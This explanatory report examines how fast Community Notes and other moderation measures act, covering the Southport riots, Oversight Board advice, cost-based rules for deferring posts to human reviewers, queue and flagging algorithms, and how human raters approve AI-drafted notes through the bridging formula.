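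Over the next 48 hours, the notes reduced new reposts by 46.1%, new likes by 44.1%, new replies by 21.9% and new views by 13.5%. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were much smaller, at 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views. The average post would have collected 2,234 reposts without a note, but only about 560 of those would have come after the note appeared. The note prevented 259 reposts, which is 46.1% of the 560 and 11.6% of the 2,234.

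Slaughter and colleagues also divided the notes into four equal groups by speed:

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall over the post's whole life | Reposts prevented per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 673 |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 285 |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 95 |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2 |

Dividing the whole-life figure by the figure for the period after the note gives the share of reposts still to come when the note arrived, which is about 50% in the fastest group and 28%, 11% and 2% in the next three. When a note arrives within the first two days, readers who see it respond nearly as strongly as they would to an earlier one, but later notes reach fewer readers. In the slowest group, views and replies grew faster than the synthetic controls predicted, by 13.6% and 27.0%, perhaps because the note drew attention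 to a post that people had forgotten. The researchers caution that these comparisons between groups are associations, since posts that get quick notes may differ in other ways.

Chuai and colleagues used a different method on a larger set of 237,180 English-language posts, written between October 2022 and June 2024. They paired each post that had displayed a note with a similar one that had not, matching them on features such as the author's followers and the post's topic. They then treated the second post as if it had received a note at the same age and compared how reposting changed in each. This difference-in-differences design assumes that the two posts would have followed parallel paths if neither had displayed a note. Reposts of the noted posts fell by an extra 61.2% on average. The effect grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth.

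Over the first 36 hours, notes reduced reposts by an average of only 14.9%, with a median of 10.1%. When Chuai and colleagues simulated every note appearing two hours after its post, total reposts fell by 52.3%. The benefit shrank with each further hour of delay, and after 24 hours it was no longer statistically significant.

Both studies could overstate the effect of notes if raters tend to approve notes on the most blatant falsehoods, which might have faded sooner anyway. Slaughter and colleagues repeated their analysis as if each note had arrived an hour early and found no effect during the extra hour, as expected if the comparison is sound. Their results were similar when they restricted the comparison to posts whose rejected notes had scored well. Chuai and colleagues also ran a placebo test, and their estimate held when they allowed for sizeable departures from parallel paths. The studies'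 different dates seem to explain some of the gap between 46.1% and 61.2%. Chuai and colleagues found that notes became more effective as the programme matured, and their estimates for the four months that Slaughter and colleagues studied ranged from 45.6% to 55.2%.

An earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), compared misleading tweets from before and after Twitter expanded the feature, rather than before and after each note appeared. It found no significant change in retweets or likes and suggested delay as a plausible reason. That fits the later results, since an effect that is large after a note appears but small over a post's life is easy to miss in totals. Meta's figures, as Chuai and colleagues report them, show a similar gap. Labels and demotion together reduced later sharing of fact-checked posts by about 80%,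 while labels on false election posts reduced total sharing by about 8%.

Notes also change who passes a post on. In Slaughter's data, posts with notes travelled through shorter chains of reposts than comparable posts without them. Chuai and colleagues found that notes had a stronger effect on people who had never interacted with the author (68.2%) than on those who had (58.6%). An author's regular followers, who are the hardest to persuade, are presumably also the hardest to reach in time because they are among the first to see a post.

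Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's "The spread of true and false news online" (2018) found that false news formed larger, deeper and more viral cascades (chains of reshares) than true news. A 2021 reanalysis by Juul and Ugander found that the differences in shape disappeared among cascades of the same size. False stories in that data reached more people but spread in much the same way, so a platform probably can't use the shape of a cascade to identify false stories early.

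### How long people take

A Community Note takes time because someone has to notice the post and write the note, and then enough people who usually disagree with each other have to rate it helpful. Chuai and colleagues found that the median time from post to displayed note was 18.1 hours and the mean was 62.9 hours. The fastest note took about an hour and a quarter. Only 13.5% of approved notes appeared before the post had collected half of its reposts.

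Other published averages differ widely. The Oversight Board's March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, gives 65.7 hours from one study of X and 26 hours from another. According to *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025), the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) reported an average of 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. The studies cover different periods and may measure from different starting points. A few notes that raters approve months late also raise a mean substantially but barely change a median, so the median of 18.1 hours is probably the best guide to a typical noted post.

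Professional fact-checkers often need many hours or days to investigate a claim. Chuai and colleagues say community fact-checking tends to be faster. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity with an interest in the answer, says in *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution* that research shows community notes can't match professionals for scale and speed. Claim matching makes the delay matter less for repeated claims. X now does something similar, automatically attaching approved notes to other posts that contain the same image or link.

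Comparable figures for platforms' own review queues are hard to find. Meta and TikTok have explained how they decide which posts reviewers see first, but not how long posts wait. The Oversight Board found in an earlier opinion that fact-checkers never review the overwhelming majority of content in Meta's fact-checking queues, partly for lack of resources.

DDIA examined all 1.76 million notes in X's public data from January 2021 to March 2025 and found that more than 90% had never appeared publicly on a post. Among notes in English, the share that did appear fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while among notes in Spanish it rose from 3.6% to 7.1%. Raters had not agreed on many of the notes that never appeared, and thousands had no ratings. The most prolific English-language contributor, a bot-like account that flagged cryptocurrency scams, submitted more than 43,000 notes, of which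 3.1% appeared.

Raters should reject some notes, either because the note is wrong or because the post was never misleading. A post can also attract several notes and needs only one. The share of posts that displayed a note is a little higher than the share of notes published, at about 15% in Chuai's data and 17% in Slaughter's. But one study that the Oversight Board cites looked only at misleading posts for which somebody had proposed an accurate note, and 74% of those posts never displayed it.

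The estimates of 11.6% and 14.9% cover only posts on which a note appeared, so the overall effect, including posts without notes, is much smaller. If all the posts in Slaughter's sample had spread equally widely, an 11.6% reduction on 17% of them would have cut total reposts by about 2%. The real figure may be higher, since popular posts probably attract more raters.

### The riots of summer 2024

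On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. False stories soon spread that he was a Muslim, an asylum seeker or a migrant who had arrived by small boat. *How Platform Design Amplified Misinformation in the Southport Attack Aftermath*, an account by an investigator who tracked the posts, says that a made-up story giving him an Arabic name was reaching millions of people within about nine hours. In the following days, rioters attacked mosques and accommodation for asylum seekers in several towns and cities.

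Demos, a British think tank, later analysed the notes that X users had proposed on posts about the attack and the riots. *The Southport riots and Twitter's failure* (Ball, 2025) reported that notes took an average of 19 hours to appear on the first day of rioting. If that delay was measured from the time of the post, it would fall in the second of Slaughter's four groups, in which notes prevented about 12% of a post's reposts.

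Only 4.6% of the notes in the Demos data were visible to the public, according to Full Fact's *One year on, has the Government learned the lessons* (2025). Posts containing misinformation whose notes stayed unpublished drew 86 million views, a count that includes only posts still online nearly a year later. *From Southport to Epping, social media's failure to act* gives two examples from Malik's research at Demos. A post that falsely called the attacker a Muslim had 1.5 million views, and one that called him an "illegal immigrant" had nearly 1.3 million. The Oversight Board cites a separate analysis of five prominent accounts that spread false information about the attack. Those accounts published 1,060 posts at the height of the riots, and one post received a note.

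Demos concluded that Community Notes were "fundamentally unfit" for such a fast-moving crisis, but speed was only part of the problem. Most of the unpublished notes were held back because too few raters with opposing views agreed on them, and rushing the raters would not make them agree. The bridging algorithm is meant to hold back notes that appeal to only one side, which can include accurate ones during a riot over immigration.

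X defended its approach in response to a report by Amnesty International on the same riots, saying that notes play "an important role in supporting the work of our safety teams", according to Brussels Signal's *Amnesty International blames Musk's X for fuelling racist violence* (2025). X seems never to have presented notes as its only safeguard. But Demos also found many threatening and hateful posts still online, which suggests that the safety teams had not made up for the missing notes. The Demos research can't establish whether quicker notes would have prevented any of the violence.

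Demos and Full Fact want platforms to add a fast track for dangerous claims, in which outside experts would help get notes published without waiting for the usual consensus. This would give the decision to a few chosen people, and users who distrust fact-checkers might well distrust the result.

A later incident suggests that police can also help limit the spread of false posts by releasing facts quickly. After a driver hit crowds at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, the police quickly disclosed the suspect's ethnicity and nationality. Full Fact credits the disclosure with helping to stop false stories from spreading further, but warns that the same tactic may not work every time. X had improved little, according to *Fuelling Hate* (2025), a campaign group's report that found no note on the vast majority of false claims about the crash.

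### The Oversight Board's advice

The Board responded to Meta's plan to expand notes beyond the United States by saying that delays, the small number of published notes and their dependence on reliable outside sources "raise serious doubts" about how far notes can address misinformation linked to harm. One of the studies it relied on found that long delays make raters significantly less likely to reach consensus, so a slow note is more likely never to appear.

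The Board advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries experiencing a crisis or protracted conflict. Rumours there can lead to violence before anyone has rated a note, and armed groups may try to manipulate the ratings. The Board's advice on elections was less strict. Notes can help voters where the press is free and civil society is active, but Meta should not introduce them before or during a major election if they could mislead voters and Meta's own testing shows that its safeguards are inadequate.

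This advice concerns where to launch the feature. It would not have helped much in Southport, because Britain was not in crisis on the morning of 29 July and X's notes were already running there. A platform in that position needs a plan for changing how notes work once a crisis begins. Meta told the Board that it had no provisions for changing or suspending notes in a crisis. Meta orders notes awaiting ratings by how recent they are and how many views the post has, and it cannot flag an urgent post for raters.

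Meta partly makes up for late notes by notifying people who had already reposted or commented on a post when a note appears on it. This reaches some of the earlier audience, but not the much larger number who read the post without reposting or commenting.

The Board acknowledged that its evidence was thin. Meta gave it some overall figures in confidence, including the average time to consensus, but not the detailed data it needed to assess the programme. The Board therefore extrapolated from research on X, which differs from Facebook and Instagram in size, users and patterns of spread. It did not evaluate how well notes had worked in the United States, or whether they were better than professional fact-checking. The opinion is also not binding on Meta, as Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board's Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* points out.

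### When the first answer is wrong

All of this favors a fast response, but early reports are often wrong or incomplete, and a reviewer who decides in the second hour has less evidence than one who decides on the second day.

The abandoned bans on the claim that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory are the best-known example of a verdict that did not last. The Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, told a parliamentary committee that platforms take a "static 'snapshot'" of debates that are still open, and so may restrict information that people later accept as valid.

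Waiting a few hours helps when the missing fact is about to become available, as when the police are about to name a suspect. The laboratory case is a weak argument for such a delay, because the evidence took more than a year to shift and a reviewer who had spent a week on the claim would probably have reached the same verdict. Setting a date to reopen the question would have been more useful.

In the meantime, reviewers can often add accurate information before they know whether a claim is true. Two hours after the Southport attack, a moderator could not have known whether the attacker was an asylum seeker, but could have checked whether the police had said so. A note stating that the police had not confirmed the claim would have stayed accurate whatever they announced later, though it would presumably have persuaded fewer people than a flat denial.

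The simulation by Chuai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is worth giving up for speed. Notes at two hours would have prevented 52.3% of reposts, against 14.9% at the raters' actual speed. If false posts all spread equally, catching just under three in ten of them at two hours would prevent as many reposts as catching all of them at the raters' actual speed. This comparison leaves out mistaken notes on true posts. If readers trust those notes just as much, a true post that received one at two hours would lose about half of its reposts. By the time the platform withdrew the note, most people who might have shared the post would have moved on.

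## Which decisions should go to a person, and what should happen while they wait?

Whether a system should act on a post or wait for a person depends on how likely the post is to be false, how much harm each kind of mistake does, what a review costs and how far the post will travel before the reviewer decides. With a numerical estimate of each, a system can calculate which posts to handle itself and which to leave to a person. Researchers call leaving a post to a person deferral.

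### A rule for deferral

Let p be the probability that a post is false. Suppose that leaving a false post up costs 1, that removing a legitimate one costs 3, and that an accurate person can settle the question for 0.2. The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary. The expected cost of each choice is:

- remove the post at once: 3(1 − p)
- leave it up: p
- ask the person: 0.2

Without a reviewer, the system should remove the post when p is above 0.75. Asking a reviewer is better than leaving the post up when p is above 0.20, and better than removing it when p is below about 0.93, so the system should ask between those values, leave the post up below them and remove it above them. The hate speech classifiers that Kayyali describes also have a lower and an upper threshold, and this arithmetic can be used to set them. A company that considered a wrongful removal no worse than leaving up a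 false post would remove posts from 0.80 upwards.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) traces such calculations to Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine people and software, generalizes them by adding the machine's penalty on the posts it decides to the person's penalty on the posts it passes on. A reviewer's mistakes then count against asking a person, as in the off-switch example.

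The fixed fee for asking a reviewer does not account for delay. Suppose half of a post's spread happens before the reviewer decides. If the post is false, half of the harm is already done by then, so the expected loss from asking is 0.2 + 0.5p. Asking is then better than leaving the post up only when p is above 0.40, and better than removing it only when p is below 0.80.

When a decision is urgent, the system should therefore send fewer posts to a reviewer, at both high and low values of p. At p = 0.85, the expected loss is 0.45 from removal and 0.625 from a slow review, so the system should remove a post that it would have sent to a quick reviewer. At p = 0.30, the expected loss is 0.30 from leaving the post up and 0.35 from a slow review, so the system should leave it up.

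If a share d of the spread comes before the decision, asking a reviewer is the best choice when p is between 0.2/(1 − d) and 2.8/(3 + d). This range closes when d reaches about 0.73. For the noted posts that Chuai and colleagues studied, a six-hour review corresponds to a d of about 0.5. The second-fastest group of notes in Slaughter's data took 12 to 23 hours. With that delay, d is about 0.72, and asking is worthwhile only if p is between 0.71 and 0.75. Different costs would change the deadline for review, but there is always a deadline if review has a cost.

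### When reviewers are scarce

The rule so far assumes that a platform can get as many reviews as it likes at 0.2 each. Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

When reviewers are busy, each review displaces another, so it takes up more than the reviewer's time. A platform can account for this by raising the penalty it assigns to each review until the queue is short enough. With a penalty of 0.5 instead of 0.2, and no delay, the system would send reviewers only posts scored between 0.50 and 0.83. If the penalty kept rising, the last posts to drop out would be those near 0.75, where removing a post and leaving it up are equally bad choices. A queue that puts the highest scores first would use reviewers' time on posts the system could safely have removed by itself.

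If a post will reach ten times as many people, both mistakes do ten times as much harm but a review takes the same amount of time, so asking a reviewer becomes worthwhile for any p between 0.02 and 0.993.

A platform also has to decide what happens to posts that reviewers never reach. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an Instagram case, unrelated to misinformation, in which a user reported an AI-generated image as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without review, then automatically closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the post only after the Oversight Board selected the case.

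### A price that follows the queue

Lykouris and Weng raise the threshold for sending a post to human review as the queue grows and lower it as the queue shrinks. In their model, posts arrive one at a time. The system keeps or removes each new post based on its best guess, decides whether to also add it to the review queue, and chooses which post a free reviewer sees next. If the reviewer finds that the first guess was wrong, they reverse the decision.

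For each post, the system uses these inputs:

- its type, meaning a group of posts with similar features
- how much harm or good posts of that type do, and how much they vary
- its lifetime, ℓ, the number of periods in which people will view it
- how quickly a reviewer can judge a post of that type
- the number of posts of the same type already waiting, Q

From the second of these, the system calculates r, the expected loss per period from relying on its best guess. If half the posts of some type are harmful and half are equally beneficial, any guess is wrong half the time and r is high. If nearly all are harmful, removing them is nearly always right and r is low. The loss over the post's lifetime, if nobody reviews it, is r × ℓ. The system sends the post for review if

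β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where β is 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime. With two types of post that both last 200 periods, β is 1/20. If r is 0.5, the system admits a new post when five or fewer of its type are waiting. If r is 0.1, it admits one only when at most one is waiting. During a surge the queue fills and only the most doubtful types get in, while on a quiet night reviewers also see posts that the system is fairly sure about. A free reviewer gets the oldest post of whichever type has the largest product of queue length and review speed.

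Fixed thresholds can't adjust like this. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which one new post arrives each period and the only reviewer needs two periods on average to check a post. If the system sends nothing for review, the reviewer sits idle when they could have checked half the posts. If it sends everything, the queue grows without limit, and the reviewer soon sees only posts that everyone has finished viewing. In the worst case, a fixed threshold does as badly as having no reviewers, because a long run of posts may all fall on the wrong side of it.

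The paper proves a limit on how much worse its rule does than an ideal plan with the same reviewers. The average excess loss grows at most with the square root of the longest post lifetime, so posts that last 100 times as long raise the limit tenfold. Under either of those simple policies, the excess can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime. The paper also proves that, in general, no fixed deterministic policy can improve on square-root growth.

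All this assumes that the harmfulness of each type of post is known. In practice the system has to estimate it from the verdicts of reviewers, who see only the posts it sends them. Lykouris and Weng show how this can go wrong on a platform that has text posts, half of them harmful, and short-lived videos, 95% of them harmful. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers never get to a video. Without verdicts on videos, the system keeps estimating that they are harmless and leaves them all up. The remedy is to reserve a place in the queue for one post at a time, chosen from the types the system has too little data on. Reviewers take that post first.

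The model assumes that reviewers are always right and that a post draws the same number of views in every period until its lifetime ends. Both assumptions fit misinformation badly. Views of ordinary tweets, for example, peak within a couple of minutes. If a post's audience shrinks by the hour, reviewing the oldest post first means reviewing the one with the least spread left to prevent. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) addresses this problem by making the penalty for waiting proportional to a post's views, which are unknown in advance.

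Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the same idea to LLMs. An LLM answers a question and reports how confident it is, for example by answering several times and counting how often the answers agree. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, so the system has to find out from experts how often each level of confidence is right. It passes a question to an expert when the LLM's accuracy at that level is below

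1 − M/c

where c is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the full cost of one more referral, including the extra waiting it causes later. That waiting mounts up quickly. By the paper's formula, if experts finish at most one question per round, clearing a queue of ten costs 55 times as much in waiting as clearing a queue of one.

Since the true accuracies are unknown, the system uses the lowest values that are plausible given the completed reviews, so it refers more questions while it has little evidence. If it used the plain average, a few lucky answers could make it stop referring questions at that level, and it would then get no more reviews to correct the estimate. When every accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold, the extra loss from having to learn the accuracies grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. Saketos and colleagues tested the method on mathematics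 and medical exam questions, which have an answer key that fact-checkers lack for a breaking rumour, and their model assumes that experts are never wrong.

### When to call a fact-checker

Around 2017, Facebook and other platforms were testing a procedure that sent a story to outside fact-checkers once enough users had flagged it as suspicious. Waiting for more flags gave better evidence but let more people see the story. In *Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News*, Kim, Tabibian and colleagues (2017) designed an algorithm called CURB to determine how many flags are enough.

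CURB tracks how many people have seen a story, how many have flagged it and how often people reshare it. It also needs data on past fact-checks, which show how often a flag turned out to be right. At each moment it sends the story for checking at the rate

(1/√q) × [a + (b − a) × F] × λ

Here λ is the rate at which new people see the story, which depends on recent posts and reshares. F is the estimated share of viewers who flag it. The probability that a story is misinformation is b when a viewer flags it and a when a viewer doesn't, and q is higher the more the platform wants to limit its fact-checkers' workload. The bracket estimates how likely the story is to be false, so the whole expression is roughly the number of people the story may be misinforming per minute, scaled to the fact-checkers' capacity. This gives the probability per minute of sending the story to fact-checkers, and the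 exact moment is random.

In most of their tests, Kim and colleagues assumed that 30% of viewers flag a fake story and 1% flag a genuine one. If about 15% of stories are fake, b is about 0.84 and a is about 0.11. Two stories might each have 1,000 views. The first has 50 flags and 100 new viewers a minute, while the second has 200 flags but only 10 new viewers a minute. Ignoring CURB's small correction for early data, the first story's rate is nearly six times the second's, although a rule that counted flags would choose the second.

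Kim and colleagues prove that this formula is optimal if the platform wants to minimise the square of the estimated rate of misinformation plus q times the square of the checking rate. The proof holds within their model, which treats every user as equally good at spotting fakes and every story as independent of the rest. The model has no queue, and it assumes that a fact-check takes no time and that a story stops spreading as soon as it goes for checking. *Limiting the Spread of Fake News on Social Media Platforms* (2018), which proposes a rival method, objected that real fact-checks take considerable time and that CURB stops only stories somebody has checked. Kim and colleagues thought a delay would be easy to add.

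Their experiments used real posts about 46 stories on Twitter and 156 on Weibo, a Chinese platform, excluding stories with more than 3,000 posts or reshares. Neither dataset recorded flags or views, so they simulated both. CURB generally beat rules based on flags alone or views alone, and it caught fake stories before they went viral. But in the simulation, the rate of new views from a post took about 19 hours to halve, while the ordinary tweets that Pfeffer and colleagues tracked faded far faster. A test with posts that faded faster and no limit on story size would have been harder.

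CURB multiplies suspicion by reach to get a single number. *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (2026) proposes a review queue that shows the two separately, as a score based on how people have replied and a forecast of further growth. A fast-growing story that may well be true can still deserve review, since the discussion may spread before anyone resolves the claim. A low forecast moves a post down the queue but does not mean the post is safe. The system can leave a thread unranked if it is unlike anything in the training data. Human reviewers check the sources, work out the context and apply the policy.

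### What to do with a post while it waits

A provisional measure is a reversible step that stays in place until a person decides. It can prevent some of the harm caused by delays in review.

Take again the case in which half of the spread comes before the decision, and suppose the platform can stop the post from spreading in the meantime. If the post is false, the hold saves 0.5. If it is legitimate, it misses half of its audience, which at the full rate would cost 1.5. But many readers will still see the post once the platform lifts the hold. If that brings the cost down to 0.75, a hold is worthwhile from p = 0.60, and the best policy has four parts:

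| Probability that the post is false | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | Leave it up |
| 0.40–0.60 | Leave it up and ask a person |
| 0.60–0.91 | Hold it and ask a person |
| Above 0.91 | Remove it |

Without the hold, removal began at 0.80. So a provisional measure lets people judge many of the posts that are more likely to be false, but posts below 0.40 still spread unreviewed.

The strongest option is to hold a post completely until a person reviews it. TikTok's practice of keeping a video out of its recommendations is milder, since followers can still find it. Researchers use the term "virality circuit breaker" for a control that activates when a post spreads unusually fast. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) describes one that caps a viral post's engagements until a moderator approves it. Other circuit breakers only stop the recommendation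 software from promoting the post.

A platform can also show people a warning before they share a post, or label the post "under review". With either measure, a true post keeps nearly all of its audience, and the label is accurate whatever the reviewer later finds. Both depend on readers paying attention, though, and the Facebook paper mentions some evidence that such nudges lose their effect over time.

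Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, estimated how much each measure might achieve. They collected tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election and fitted a model to 454 bursts of activity, totalling about 10.5 million posts. In the model, each post raises a story's "virality" by an amount that depends on how many followers its author has, and virality fades as people lose interest. They then reran the bursts in the model with different measures in place.

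| Simulated measure | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Remove everything about the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove everything about the story after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Cut virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Nudge that reduces sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Nudge that reduces sharing by 20% | 40.3% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
| More aggressive combination | 63.0% |

After four hours, cutting virality by 10% does nearly as well as deleting everything, which seems a strong argument for provisional measures. But virality is the exponent in the model's formula for new posts, so cutting it by 10% is not the same as showing a post to 10% fewer people. If virality was multiplying the baseline by e⁵, or about 148, a 10% cut reduces the next five minutes' posts by 39%. The model doesn't show which change to a platform's software would have that effect.

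In the modest combination, the circuit breaker trips for only 5% of events, after two hours. Two hours later, the platform removes a fifth of those events. The combination also includes a 10% nudge and account bans, including bans on large or verified accounts that appear in three separate incidents. The nudge alone achieves about half of the total benefit, so most of the benefit probably doesn't depend on anyone reviewing posts quickly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues stress that nobody has tested these results on a real platform. Their totals also include every post about a story, presumably including some that disputed it.

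### The laptop story

In the autumn of 2020, Facebook sent the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop to fact-checkers and "temporarily demoted it while waiting for a reply" (Zuckerberg, 2024). In a letter to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, Zuckerberg wrote that the FBI had warned the company beforehand about a possible Russian disinformation operation concerning the Biden family and Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company. He added that, in retrospect, Facebook should not have demoted the story.

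Republicans treated the letter as a confession. The Office of Rep. Meuser (2024) wrote to Zuckerberg that his company's conduct could "easily be construed as election interference" and might well have affected the result. Mace (2024), another Republican in Congress, called the conduct censorship that followed FBI warnings, and used the case to demand that the White House stop pressing platforms to remove content. Armstrong (2024), writing for the left-leaning watchdog Media Matters, countered that right-wing outlets were using the letter to support "longstanding and baseless claims" of censorship.

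A hold was a defensible choice given what the company knew at the time, because it had a specific warning from the FBI and a hold, unlike removal, could be reversed. But the calculation that made holds attractive from 0.60 assumed that a legitimate post gets much of its audience back. A story about a candidate loses most of its value on election day, so lifting the hold afterwards restores very little. The source of the warning also matters, because a security agency can supply evidence that a platform lacks but is part of a government with an interest in the election.

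Facebook could have set the demotion to lapse after a few hours unless a fact-checker had found something wrong. That would have limited the harm to a true story, but also the protection against a fabricated one. Instead, Zuckerberg wrote, the company no longer demotes posts in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers. Anchorage Daily News' *Zuckerberg says Biden White House pressured Facebook over some covid-19 content* (2024) reported that Meta would wait for the results before taking any action. House Republicans celebrated "a big win for free speech", according to Fortune (2024). The change meant that false posts in the programme could spread at full speed until the fact-checkers finished. Less than five months later, Meta announced the end of the American programme, which supplied the verdicts it had promised to wait for.

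### One verdict, many posts

Claim matching avoids the wait altogether for repeated claims, and a thousand copies cost one review.

If a reviewer with a 5% error rate judges 1,000 different posts, about 50 decisions will be wrong, spread across many subjects. If the same reviewer judges one claim and the software applies the verdict to 1,000 posts, there is a 95% chance of no errors and a 5% chance of 1,000. The expected number of errors is 50 either way, but in the second case a single mistake can silence everyone who made a particular true statement. The software can also match the wrong posts, such as one that quotes a hoax to debunk it.

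The best-documented failure involved copies of an image, not of a claim, and did not concern misinformation. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest, with three officers beating a figure on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank, where Meta stores fingerprints of material that breaks its rules. CDT (2022), an American digital rights group, noted that Meta had published little about these banks.

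A reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon to Meta's bank of images for automatic removal, and the software removed it wherever it appeared. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won. Each successful appeal restored one post, but the software kept removing other copies because Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

Reviewers decided nearly all of the 215 appeals correctly, but none of those decisions reached the bank. The appeals could have been unusually good evidence of an error in the bank because they all pointed to one entry. The Board told Meta to recheck any entry with many successful appeals, set deadlines for removing wrong entries, and publish error rates for each policy.

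Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* accepted the first two points in part. It described an "appeals circuit breaker", already in use for some banks, which suspends an entry after a few successful appeals until someone reviews it again. For some established banks, staff pull out entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Meta refused to publish error rates for each bank, arguing that a later step may correct an earlier mistake. In this case, a second reviewer repeated the mistake on appeal, upholding the removal under a different policy from the first.

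The deferral rule is a reason to review entries more carefully before adding them. If software will copy a verdict 1,000 times, a wrongful removal counts as a loss of 3,000 instead of 3, so a second review, which counts as a loss of 0.2, is worthwhile even when the first reviewer is 99.9% sure. Unlike entries for violent images, entries based on facts also need an expiry date, as the laboratory-leak bans showed.

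### Deciding before the post exists

Some false claims are predictable. Before every election, somebody will post the wrong polling day, and the election office publishes the correct date weeks ahead. Staff can write the correction and choose the response in advance, so reviewers don't have to start from nothing when the first post appears. Meta says some of its teams fill their banks before elections and other high-risk periods for this reason.

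Preparing a response in advance lets people decide without time pressure, but they have to decide before they know all the facts. If a flood really does force officials to change polling day, a system prepared to remove posts about a changed date will remove the only accurate ones, faster and more thoroughly than an unprepared system would. A plan therefore needs a named person who can suspend it immediately, and preferably a direct way to contact the election office.

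Crises are harder to plan for because nobody knows beforehand what the rumours will be, but a platform can still agree in advance how to weigh mistakes. Suppose its crisis plan doubles the weight it gives to leaving a false post up, and half of the spread still happens before a reviewer decides. Review is then the best choice for p between 0.20 and 0.70, instead of between 0.40 and 0.80. The system sends more of the doubtful posts to reviewers and removes more of the likely falsehoods without review. Agreeing on the weights before a crisis lets people debate them first and publish the result.

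Taiwan's government is known for preparing a different response. The ministry concerned quickly answers a spreading rumour with a short official rebuttal, often a funny one. The original post stays up, so a mistaken rebuttal does much less harm than a mistaken removal. If the harm from a mistaken rebuttal were 0.5 instead of 3, answering would be better than silence from p = 0.33. Officials have to decide beforehand who may publish without further clearance. The weakness of this approach is that a ministry is a poor judge of rumours about itself.

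The designs differ in speed, how easily a platform can undo a mistake, and what they leave for a person to decide.

| Design | Speed | Undoing a mistake | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal above a threshold | Seconds | An appeal restores the post but not its lost audience | The threshold, then any appeals |
| Review before any action | Hours or days | No restriction to undo during the wait, but the spread of a false post is permanent | Each post |
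| Queue-based rule of Lykouris and Weng | First guess at once, review when the queue allows | The reviewer reverses a wrong guess | The posts on which guessing costs most |
| CURB | Depends on flags and new views, plus the time a fact-check takes | Unchecked stories stay untouched | Whether a story is false |
| Hold or demotion until review | Minutes | Easy to lift, but a late audience may be worthless | Whether to lift the measure or make it permanent |
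| Warning before sharing, or "under review" label | Seconds | Easy to withdraw | The wording, and later the verdict |
| Claim matching | Seconds after the first verdict | Staff must correct the stored verdict and restore every copy | One claim, for all its copies |
| Prepared removal or correction | Seconds | Staff must notice that the facts have changed | The response, before any post exists |
| Prepared official rebuttal | As fast as staff can write | A retraction misses some readers, but the original post stays up | Who may answer, and what to say |

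## How do human raters control AI-written Community Notes?

On X, an AI system can draft a Community Note within an hour of a post, but readers do not see the note until human raters have approved it. No single rater can approve a note, because a formula combines their ratings into a verdict.

### How ratings become a verdict

A rater marks a proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the bridging algorithm, which predicts the rating r that a rater u gives a note n:

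r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful
- i_u is how generous this rater usually is
- f_u and f_n are numbers for the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two match
- i_n is how helpful raters find the note once the formula has allowed for everything else

The algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. Raters don't have to declare a political allegiance, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the viewpoint numbers closely follow left–right politics, with negative values on the left. The note's score is i_n, and X's guide to the algorithm has long given 0.40 as the standard threshold for Helpful status.

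In an invented example, 100 equally generous people rate two notes. Eighty lean left (f_u = −1), 20 lean right (f_u = +1), and μ is 0.3.

| | Left-leaning raters in favour | Right-leaning raters in favour | Total in favour | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.2 |
| Note B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula has to predict 1 for everyone on the left and 0 for everyone on the right:

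- left: 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 1
- right: 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0

Adding the two lines gives i_n = 0.2, which makes f_n −0.5. The formula attributes most of the note's support to its viewpoint, so X does not show the note. Another 800 left-leaning supporters would not change the score. Note B has the same total support, but the two sides agree, so f_n is 0 and the score is 0.5.

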